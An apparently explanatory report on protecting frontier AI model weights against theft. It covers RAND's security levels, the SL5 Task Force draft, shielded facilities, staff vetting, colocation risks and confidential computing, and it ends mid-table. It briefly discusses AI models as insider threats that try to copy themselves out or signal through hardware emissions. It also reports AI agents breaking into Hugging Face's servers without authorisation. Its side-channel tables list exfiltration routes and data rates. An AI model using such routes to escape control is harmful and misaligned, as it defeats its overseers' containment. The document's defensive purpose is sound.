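# Securing frontier AI model weights: what it would require of data centres and servers, what it would cost, and how many model instances it would allow

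## What is being protected, and against whom

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. A large language model has billions or even trillions of them, and together they determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Developers such as Anthropic keep their models' weights private and sell access to the models over the internet, so customers can send text and get text back without access to the file. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

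Weight security is the effort to prevent the theft of a model's private weights. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The most demanding form of weight security protects against the intelligence services of the most capable states. That would change how developers build data centres, which machines may hold a model and how much data may leave a site. It would also restrict where a model can run, and therefore how many copies can run at once and how many people and software agents they can serve.

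### The file

The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the number of bits used to store each one. A model with one trillion weights would take up about one terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) per weight, two terabytes at 16 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. This example is hypothetical because developers of closed models rarely publish such details. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put frontier models in the range of terabytes, relying on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

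A terabyte of weights is hard to send across a network unnoticed, though it fits on a pocket-sized drive. RAND thinks the size helps the defender, because large transfers are easier to monitor or prevent. The ideas behind a model are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable training technique can leak in a brief conversation, whereas weights are a discrete object that a developer can gather in one place and guard.

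Stealing weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it, and a thief avoids the training cost. RAND cites figures from 2024, with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief would still need hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the weights fit). RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

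The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes how users can run open-weight models on their own hardware and strip out the safety constraints, while the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts. No one can recall weights once they are out, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Someone who stole a closed model would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open one, except that the developer never agreed to it and may not know.

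A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit between machines, but a chip has to multiply the user's input by their true values to produce output. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for a model of this size. So a readable copy of the weights exists somewhere in the machine for as long as the model runs. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that hide data from the machine's operator during use, can limit where in the machine that copy is exposed. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step to take, but RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

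### The machines that hold it

An AI data centre is a large industrial building filled with racks, or cabinets of computing equipment. The important components are the accelerators, specialised chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic for training models and for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. In one current design, a single rack holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Air cannot easily carry that much heat out of so small a space, so pumps circulate liquid through the rack. Fast links let the accelerators in a rack work as one machine, a wider network joins the racks, and fibre connects the building to its customers. Storage servers keep the weights file and load it onto the accelerators when needed, and technicians enter to replace failed parts. An attacker could get in through any of this equipment or through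 the technicians. RAND wants developers to secure the supply chain, including that of the air conditioners, well before they start building defences against states.

An instance is one copy of the weights, loaded on accelerators and ready to process requests. No accelerator in common use can hold a terabyte of weights, so the operator spreads the copy across several. A stream is one conversation or agent that the instance is serving. Many streams can share an instance because the hardware can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to many users' inputs in the same step. Each additional stream needs memory for its own conversation so far, but not another copy of the weights.

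The figures in this example are assumptions. If a one-terabyte model is split evenly across eight accelerators, each holds 125 gigabytes of weights, and a rack of 72 accelerators holds nine instances. If each instance can serve 100 streams at an acceptable speed, the rack can serve 900. A user running five agents at once takes up five of those streams.

A new instance creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen, whereas a new stream does not. If the instance runs in a different building under a different operator, both need the same protection as the first building and operator.

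### Attackers and security levels

Most discussion of how much protection is enough uses terms from the RAND study cited above, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). The researchers interviewed some 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights. These include software flaws, stolen passwords, eavesdropping on signals from equipment, tampering by suppliers, bribery, extortion and, at the extreme, an armed break-in or a military takeover of the site. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

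Before drawing up the list, RAND had sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class, from 1 to 5, and RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which of five security levels. A defence generally enters at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack that it blocks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which the table condenses. (They write WSL1 to WSL5 for the same levels, to tell them apart from a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets.)

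| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time behind one operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
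| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher. Insiders have far less money than the table suggests, but they start with legitimate access. RAND recommends reducing the number of people who can access the weights, forcing all access through narrow software interfaces, and having two independent layers of security in case one fails.

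SL4 should withstand the routine operations of the best intelligence services. The top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 operations of this size a year, so a leading AI developer cannot safely assume that it won't be a target. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It calls for protections built into dedicated hardware and raises the number of independent layers to four.

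SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that a leading state prioritises most. It calls for eight layers and, except for copies in production use, a network with no outside connection. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers, whereas SL1 to SL4 systems "can likely thwart" theirs. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, expected developers to need help from the national security community, and suggested that developing what was missing might take about five years.

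These levels are based on expert judgement, which is weakest for SL4 and SL5, where the stakes are highest. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The $10 million budget is also a poor guide to what would deter a state that already has the tools and access, because one more attack costs it much less than the total cost of building that capability.

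The five classes also leave out the model itself as an attacker, a threat that has since become harder to ignore. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat advanced AI systems as a new type of insider threat and prepare for a model that tries to copy itself out. This was mostly a forecast at the time. CBS News reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The break-in shows that AI agents can get into systems without authorisation, though it was not a theft of closed weights.

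### Keeping the copies in few places

Nevo and colleagues single out eight measures as urgent, most of which a company could achieve within about a year if it prioritised them. One is to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of systems that control and monitor access. In the main text RAND already places this at SL2 and calls it a prerequisite for many other controls. Strong defences around one copy don't protect another copy left on a less secure machine, and RAND lists such stray copies as a separate attack vector. In May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

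RAND's recommendation limits the number of systems, but not the number of model instances that may run on them. One very large, well-guarded site could run thousands of instances and still comply. Whether the recommendation reduces the number of instances depends on how much computing power is at sites that qualify, and very little of today's capacity was built to meet SL5.

### The record so far

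In 2024, RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

This short list is weak evidence that SL4 and SL5 attackers have not stolen model weights. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks known to them never became public. A competent theft of weights also leaves the original file in place. The public record would probably look much the same whether or not a state had already taken a frontier model. The list is better evidence about criminals, who tend to sell what they steal or boast about it.

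Estimates of current protection are informal. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people working to give American developers the option of SL5. In May 2025 she guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. This was her own estimate, and no developer has to publish the information that would confirm it. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' approaches to technical risk mitigation vary widely, but they were writing about safeguards in general, not weight security in particular.

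The newest evidence is indirect. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, which suggests that protecting weights during use was still unfinished in July 2026. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could expand its market. That is a reason to be cautious about the proposals on testing and auditing, but less so about the two hardware items.

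RAND has become more hopeful about feasibility for one type of site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that operators could build today from proven technologies. It would give developers much stronger protection, but its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would remove much of the convenience of a commercial service. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This does not contradict the 2024 assessment, which concerned models that interact with the internet.

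### Requirements and mandates

RAND offers its levels as benchmarks and explicitly not as a standard. They describe what a site would need to withstand a given attacker, but do not specify whether any particular model should have that protection. Requirements are also distinct from mandates. A requirement is a condition a site must meet, such as having no cable between the network holding the weights and the internet, and an inspector could check it no matter who owned the building. A mandate is the power to make someone comply, and it can come from a law, a customer's contract or, more weakly, a company's promise to itself.

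Whether a strict security requirement is voluntary or mandatory affects the number of model instances as well as the security of the weights. A developer that adopts the requirement by choice narrows its own selection of sites, while its rivals carry on as before. If a government imposes the same requirement on the whole industry, every developer has to compete for the same secured capacity, meaning the computing power in sites and machines that meet the requirement.

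## The building: walls, shielding and the people allowed inside

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, has begun to turn RAND's highest security level into rules that an architect could work from. In a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues assume the same attacker as RAND, with a billion-dollar budget, expertise years ahead of anything public and access that a state has built up over decades. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated on 4 June under the same version number, contains 43 controls in ten families.

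By March 2026 the task force's technical track had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Some of the people who would have to follow the rules therefore helped to shape them, though the task force notes that being listed does not imply endorsement.

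The goal is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a developer switch it on within six months of deciding to. The task force mainly has in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and uses its models mostly for internal work, and only secondarily to serve customers.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills them in for SL5. For example, NIST's control on entry vestibules leaves the locations blank, and the task force specifies every entrance and exit of the protected zone. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff. Later versions will add the rest, building on the US military's rules for classified cloud systems.

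### From the fence to the rack

The building rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which are rooms or buildings where American agencies and their contractors handle highly classified information. Thiergart and colleagues keep an applicable subset of its construction rules and replace the parts that depend on government. A SCIF for AI protects the company's secrets and its "covered models", the ones the company has decided need SL5, rather than classified information. The company vets people itself instead of relying on government clearances, and its chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility.

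Any system with a network path to the protected models or secrets must sit inside a Red Zone. Systems in a Black Zone have no such path, though they may be in the same building. This division stops an attacker from reaching the models or secrets through a poorly guarded office computer. A researcher who connects to the protected network from a San Francisco office needs a Red Zone there too, even if the data centre is far away. Fences and controlled areas around each zone give guards a chance to catch intruders before they reach the wall.

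The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, so that nobody can climb over a partition or through a false ceiling. The barrier must also muffle sound to keep people in the next room from listening to staff. The task force forbids windows except where safety codes require them, and those must stay shut and block light and radio signals. Windows can expose speech as well as what is visible inside. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions researchers who recovered a conversation by watching through a telescope as a hanging light bulb vibrated.

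Each entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors that checks one person at a time, which stops an intruder from following an employee in or using a borrowed badge. Sensors cover the entry points and the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if it is not. The 5-minute limit seems to apply here, because a server rack cannot be locked in such a container while it is running.

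Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder finds readable weights and copies them at one gigabyte per second. He would have 300 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model after 5 minutes and 900 gigabytes after 15.

The next rules protect against attackers who stay outside. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and draws power in patterns that depend partly on the data it is processing. Engineers call these unintended leaks side channels, and the US government calls its standards against eavesdropping on them TEMPEST. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone with an antenna could reconstruct the image on a monitor from its stray radio waves. Radio shielding around the Red Zone stops an attacker from picking up a server's radio waves, and power conditioning stops him from reading the patterns in its power use from the electricity supply.

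Encryption keys are an obvious target because they are short. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It judges today's AI hardware to be poorly defended against this kind of attack, though the evidence is thin because chip designs are proprietary and outside researchers can't easily study them.

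The racks that hold the weights need a second shield. Following NSA specification 94-106, it must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which reduces their power to one ten-billionth. The inner shield still works if the outer one has a gap, and it separates the racks from other equipment in the same room. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an advanced AI system might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions.

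Cables that carry traffic from the weight-holding systems out of the Red Zone must run through hardened conduits with alarms, even when the traffic is encrypted. An attacker who reaches a cable could still record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later if they find a flaw in the encryption. All equipment inside the zone must be wired, because a wireless device would give an attacker a transmitter inside the shielding.

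All of these measures are aimed at thieves, eavesdroppers and infiltrators. The facility rules do not specifically address attack from the air, although keeping the models available is one of the draft's stated objectives. In March 2026, drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

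### Who may go in

The task force sorts every job in a company into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. Two people, at least one of them SenL-5, must also approve operations on the weights.

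The two-person rule stops a lone insider from plugging in a device or carrying a drive out unobserved. It is less effective against a state that recruits both people. NIST suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties to make collusion harder.

Vetting is the weaker part of the scheme. Staff at all levels fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance questionnaire. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicant and referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 face restrictions that continue after they leave the job.

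But a company is limited to sources it can lawfully access, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may not be enough against a leading intelligence service. They say the government might help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. They are also unsure whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring they want, or how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard. These doubts are serious because two people with SenL-5 status are often the last barrier in the plan.

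### Pipes, power lines and contractors

Data centre operators have had little reason to deal with most of this before. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, surveyed the most widely used standards and found that they rarely require enough control of emanations outside classified settings. Governments have long experience of controlling emanations in SCIFs. But a SCIF might be an office, whereas an AI data centre needs enormous amounts of power and cooling, and every pipe and cable that supplies them has to pass through the shield.

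The draft covers this in one sentence, which requires openings for ventilation, power and fire suppression to preserve the integrity of the perimeter. MIRI's survey of possible leaks describes several that this rule would have to prevent. A steel wall that blocks radio waves may carry ultrasound. Cooling pipes carry sound through both the metal and the water, and the water also conducts electrical signals. Power lines can carry data, and shops sell modems that use them this way.

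| Route | Rate given by MIRI (bits per second) | Illustrative time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field, through a metal cage at 1.5 metres | 40 | 6,300 years |
| Power line, using software alone | 1,000 | 250 years |
| Radio from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 2.5 years |
| Ultrasound in air, at 6 metres | 180,000 | 1.4 years |
| Electrical signal in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (MIRI's estimate) | 1 year at 250,000 |
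| Power line, using a hidden modem | At least several million | 1 month at 3 million |
| Ultrasound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17 million | 5 days |

The last column is calculated by simple division and assumes that the channel runs without interruption. The ultrasound figures come from experiments with purpose-built transmitters, and the steel figure is for a clean, flat surface. An attacker would have to hide such a transmitter inside the facility, place a receiver within range, and keep both running unnoticed. The table is most useful as a guide to which openings matter most. Software alone can use only the slow channels, because the fast ones require someone to install hardware.

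Technicians and spare parts are a serious security problem. In colocation sites, where several companies rent racks in one building, short-term local contractors often do routine maintenance and servers change constantly, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Colocation accounts for roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A developer with its own building can control visitors more easily, but it still has to replace parts that fail.

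As an illustration, if 5 percent of a site's 100,000 accelerators needed hands-on work each year, and each job occupied two SenL-5 staff for two hours, the site would need 20,000 hours of their time a year, or about 11 full-time people. A large company could manage this on these assumptions, so the harder task is probably finding people who can both pass the vetting and do the repairs.

Escorts can watch what a technician does, but they can't see inside the parts he brings. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before anyone installs them. The task force requires inspection and testing of components, including X-rays, and acceptance tests on a sample of accelerators. Sampling can detect widespread tampering but is unlikely to catch a single well-placed device. According to MIRI's formula, if a fraction *p* of the parts is compromised and inspectors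 check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten checks would therefore find a compromised part 65 percent of the time if one part in ten is compromised, but only 1 percent of the time if one in a thousand is. Both figures assume that inspectors always recognise a compromised part.

Bastille calls shielding a whole data centre impractical, because seals degrade and utilities have to come through the wall. It has a commercial interest in this claim, since it recommends detecting wireless devices instead and sells equipment that does so. But MIRI, which sells no such equipment, also expects it to be difficult to make enclosures around AI racks meet the NSA specification, because the racks need airflow, heavy power cables and optical links.

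### Tolerating a small leak

MIRI avoids the difficulty by allowing a little leakage. Its study is about verifying international agreements on AI, not preventing theft. In its scenario, a country or company has agreed to limits on what its chips may do, and inspectors monitor the network cables to check compliance. The building's owner might try to smuggle data past the monitors, and MIRI examines how cheaply the inspectors could prevent this.

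The key relation is the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate *C* at which a channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

*B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. A defender can lower *C* by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the signal must be about 62 decibels weaker than the noise, a factor of 1.4 million. Using a jammer to add noise reduces the amount of shielding needed.

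A zero-leakage rule would also have to block slow magnetic fields, which pass through metal cages. These carry only a few dozen bits per second, which is too slow for moving weights, so a defender who tolerates leaks of a few kilobits per second can ignore them. MIRI calculates that even a fairly small model, with 70 billion weights at one byte each, would take over three years to move at 5 kilobits per second. By the same arithmetic, the one-terabyte model would take about 50 years.

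The tolerance makes simpler construction possible. In MIRI's example, an enclosure of ordinary sheet metal surrounds eight racks. Cables, air and water enter through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, which weaken escaping signals. Inside, a jammer emits random noise. A receiver subtracts the known noise pattern and checks for any remaining signal, so an attacker can't overpower the jammer without being noticed. The cooling water falls through open air into a tank, which breaks the column of water that would otherwise carry sound. Grounding the tank's water blocks electrical signals.

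Power cables need more care, because a site could install certified filters and still leak data faster than it should. Commercially available filters built to TEMPEST standards typically let through frequencies of a few kilohertz. MIRI estimates the remaining capacity at 10,000 to 66,000 bits per second for each cable. With 64 cables feeding the eight racks, the total could reach 4.3 million bits per second, enough to move a terabyte in about three weeks. Adding noise to each cable brings the rate down to tens of bits per second.

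MIRI estimates that the parts for one group would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. This assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design. It shows that the metal and electronics need not be expensive, but it doesn't give the price of a secure building.

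Another problem with applying the result to theft is that detection may not deter a thief. MIRI's adversary loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once, so a good chance of detection is enough to deter it. A foreign intelligence service may accept detection if it already has the information it wanted. Small secrets can also leak quickly. At 5 kilobits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second, and a page of text describing a training method in a few seconds. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to read them.

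Preventing theft is easier in one respect than the problem MIRI considers. MIRI has to assume that the building's owner is hiding transmitters from the inspectors, whereas a developer protecting its own weights wants to find any transmitters and can open any rack. A limit of a few kilobits per second therefore looks reasonable for the weights, provided the developer protects keys and research secrets in some other way.

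### New buildings and old ones

The task force argues that companies can't add its measures at short notice. IAPS agrees that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only way. Armag, for example, says in *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* that a prefabricated commercial data centre can become a SCIF, but that nearly every part of the structure has to change, including the walls, soundproofing, radio shielding and security systems. MIRI's retrofit is easier because it has a lower security target and uses the existing building as a shell around new metal rooms.

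Some measures need to be planned earlier than others. A company should decide the site layout first, because fences and controlled areas need land around the zone. The original drawings should include the continuous barrier, the shielding and the routes for pipes and power, and Thiergart and colleagues want TEMPEST protection designed into construction as far as practicable. Shielded racks affect the floor plan and the cooling, so a company should at least leave room for them. Chips have the longest lead time, because their makers must add security features years before production.

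Sensors, jammers, wireless detection and escorts can be added later, as can vestibules if the entrances have space. Personnel controls fall somewhere in between, because a company can write an access rule in a day but needs time to recruit and vet the staff who will enforce it.

A developer that wants to switch on SL5 within six months must therefore already have the building. It could run the site commercially until then, but builders and ordinary technicians would have had years of access before the strict rules began, and any device they had hidden would be inside the shield. The US Department of Defense's design criteria for SCIFs, *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), cover a construction security plan and a site security manager as well as the finished walls. A dormant SL5 site would need similar control from the first day of construction, or a very thorough search before activation.

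Nobody has yet published results from a working SL5 data centre. Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme where she is a mentor.

### What the task force has not decided

Some of the most expensive choices remain open. The draft requires 100 decibels of shielding for racks that process covered models, but the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists whether a reduced specification would be enough. The government has compromised on its own rules before. In 2012, the officials who maintain the ODNI's *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the construction manual for SCIFs, removed an encryption standard because commercial alarm systems couldn't meet it.

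The right amount of shielding depends on how close an attacker can get, and the task force hasn't settled that either. TEMPEST standards classify this distance by zone. NATO's strictest, Zone 0, assumes an attacker about one metre away and typically calls for at least 100 decibels of shielding, according to a manufacturer's guide, *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*. A site with a wide guarded perimeter might need less, because signals weaken with distance, unless an attacker has already hidden a receiver indoors.

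The task force has also left open whether to isolate the weights by rack, by room or by building. Isolation by rack would let a company convert part of an existing hall, but technicians would have to open and reseal a shield for every repair. A separate building would need fewer shielded doors but would rule out most shared sites. The choice would largely decide how much of today's computing capacity could qualify. A related question is how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression, since these systems could link the zones even if no data cable does.

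Under the draft, a company certifies itself through its chief security officer or site security manager. That person works for the business that loses money whenever a hall stands idle, and no outsider has to confirm that the walls are sound or the escorts present. The task force asks whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It may be enough for a company that adopts SL5 to protect its own property, since a false certificate would mostly harm the company itself. A customer or government relying on the certificate would have good reason to want an independent inspector.

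No government standard for these buildings is ready to replace the draft. The programme for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July listed Thiergart presenting the overlay and a RAND speaker discussing a standard for SL3. NIST's own draft from the same month, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), covers the computing environment. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST has left it to a related initiative to cover the building, its power and cooling, and its personnel.

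## Dedicated servers and the chips inside them

Walls and guards keep outsiders away from the racks, but they do much less against another customer who runs software on the same machine, or who rents the next rack and is allowed in the building. Cloud companies usually share hardware among many customers, known as tenants, to keep the machines busy. A rule requiring dedicated servers would forbid some of that sharing, because a dedicated server holds one organisation's protected model and runs no other party's work. Confidential computing instead lets the model run on a machine that may have other tenants or an operator the developer doesn't trust, and uses the hardware to isolate the model from them.

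### How far apart tenants can be

Separation ranges from a shared machine to a dedicated building. The five steps described here are ordered for convenience and are not an official scale.

On a shared machine, a program called a hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual machines and gives each tenant its own, so only software separates the tenants. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker may break out of a virtual machine and reach the host computer or its neighbours' memory, exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, or use the shared virtual network to manipulate model weights. A tenant can also learn something about a neighbour without breaking any software barrier. ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* describes a team that used a program with no special permissions to watch how busy an accelerator was. From the fluctuations, the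 team could tell whether a developer had trained the system on a particular piece of data. This attack reveals training data and not weights, but the flaw is in the hardware, so a fix could take years.

A dedicated server runs only one customer's software at a time, but a previous customer could have altered its firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. They could have done this on the accelerators or on the management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators restart and reconfigure the server remotely. The trade publication Cyber Security News recommends checking the firmware on both whenever a machine changes hands. Other current customers can also still attack the shared network, storage and operator's management software.

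A dedicated rack gives one tenant every machine in the cabinet and usually the switch that connects them. Another tenant who wants to plug in a device now has to open that cabinet, which he can still do if the locks and cameras are poor. He can also place a receiver in his own rack to pick up stray signals. Traffic that leaves the dedicated rack still crosses a shared network.

A dedicated cluster is a group of racks with its own network, storage and management software. Other tenants no longer have a direct digital route to the weights, but they still share the cluster's power supply, cooling, corridors and maintenance contractors. An attack on the cooling controls could shut the cluster down, and a shared power line could carry data out.

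A dedicated building has no neighbouring tenants, which leaves employees, suppliers, intruders and anyone who gets in over an outside connection as possible attackers. Ownership also matters, because a landlord who runs the building for its only tenant still has people inside. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore reviewed security standards for a site with a single owner and a single tenant, used for training frontier models.

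The SL5 Task Force's draft leaves the degree of isolation open, but it rules out sharing a machine with another company. It confines the weights to a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network that may run only software the developer has tested, approved and signed, a condition that another company's software is very unlikely to meet.

### A rival in the next rack

*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) argues against sharing a building. Shah, a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman point out that more than 90 percent of public data centres are colocation sites, and that an American company could be training its best model inches from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. The tenant, or a technician the tenant has recruited, could plant a listening device or swap a component for an altered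 one, which takes much less skill than a remote hack.

They also see digital risks. Researchers regularly find flaws in virtualisation software, GPUs, and management and cooling systems, and some of these flaws have let one tenant look into another's environment or disrupt it. Operators can patch each flaw once they know about it, but sharing makes unknown flaws easier to exploit.

Data centre tenants may have little choice about their neighbours. According to Shah and Feldman, vacancies have been close to zero for three years, and landlords rarely say who else rents space on the same floor. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing heavily in Southeast Asia, where American companies are also looking for space and US regulators have no jurisdiction.

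Shah and Feldman argue that colocation gives tenants an opportunity to steal model weights, but they don't cite a case in which one stole them from a neighbour. The 90 percent figure also counts buildings, and colocation has a much smaller share of computing capacity. The opportunity is still real, and they want regulators to set minimum standards for access, staff screening and hardware vetting. They also mention a US rule from January 2025, now effectively abandoned, that would have kept weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Such a rule would limit digital access to the weights but do little about physical access, since a separate server can stand beside a rival's.

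### How confidential computing works

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how a developer could run a model on a cloud company's machines without giving that company access to the weights. The developer first encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage. The key stays in a key management service, which holds keys and controls who may use them. The remaining steps happen each time a machine loads the model.

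1. The processor creates a sealed area of memory, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave. The hardware stops other programs, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from reading it. It also turns off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key that is rooted in the chip. The signed document is called an attestation. It also contains a temporary public key that belongs to this enclave.
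3. The enclave sends the attestation to the key management service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights key with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it back. Only that enclave can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the journey to the accelerator, and sends them across. The accelerator decrypts them into its own private memory, does the computation and encrypts the output before sending it out.

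In a stricter version, the accelerator provides its own attestation and receives the key directly. The rest of the server then only passes along encrypted data that it can't read. In a looser version, for accelerators with no confidential mode, the processor's enclave takes control of the accelerator and sends it unencrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this looser version is not fully secure.

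An attestation shows which software is running, but a bug in the enclave program could still leak the weights after every check has passed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the developer and the cloud company to be able to inspect the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and confirms that the results are identical. When someone finds a flaw, the developer has to remove the faulty version's fingerprint from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could run that version, pass the checks and get the key.

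The key management service is an obvious target. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the access policy and decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own service instead, which takes considerable engineering work. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the enclave to generate the key and never release it. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so one would have to stay switched on indefinitely to store the key. A simpler precaution is to keep the service disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights.

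Confidential computing has advanced since RAND judged it unready in 2024. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into commercial inference, but they still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production. Companies have trouble managing keys at scale, and they don't know how to investigate an incident when they can't look inside the enclave.

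Standards are also starting to cover it. In June, ETSI (2026), a European standards body, released a security baseline for platforms that train and run AI models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the baseline's mechanisms include confidential computing and the isolation of accelerators.

### The effect on speed

Encryption slows a machine down, but the measured slowdown varies between tests. The table shows the throughput lost when the operator turns on the confidential mode in two generations of NVIDIA accelerators, the H100 and the newer, Blackwell-family B200.

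| Test | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), mostly generating output | About 1.5% |
| Same | Eight B200s | Same model and workload | About 3% |
| Same | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, inference | 35–39% |
| Same | Eight B200s | Training in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion weights | 10–13% |
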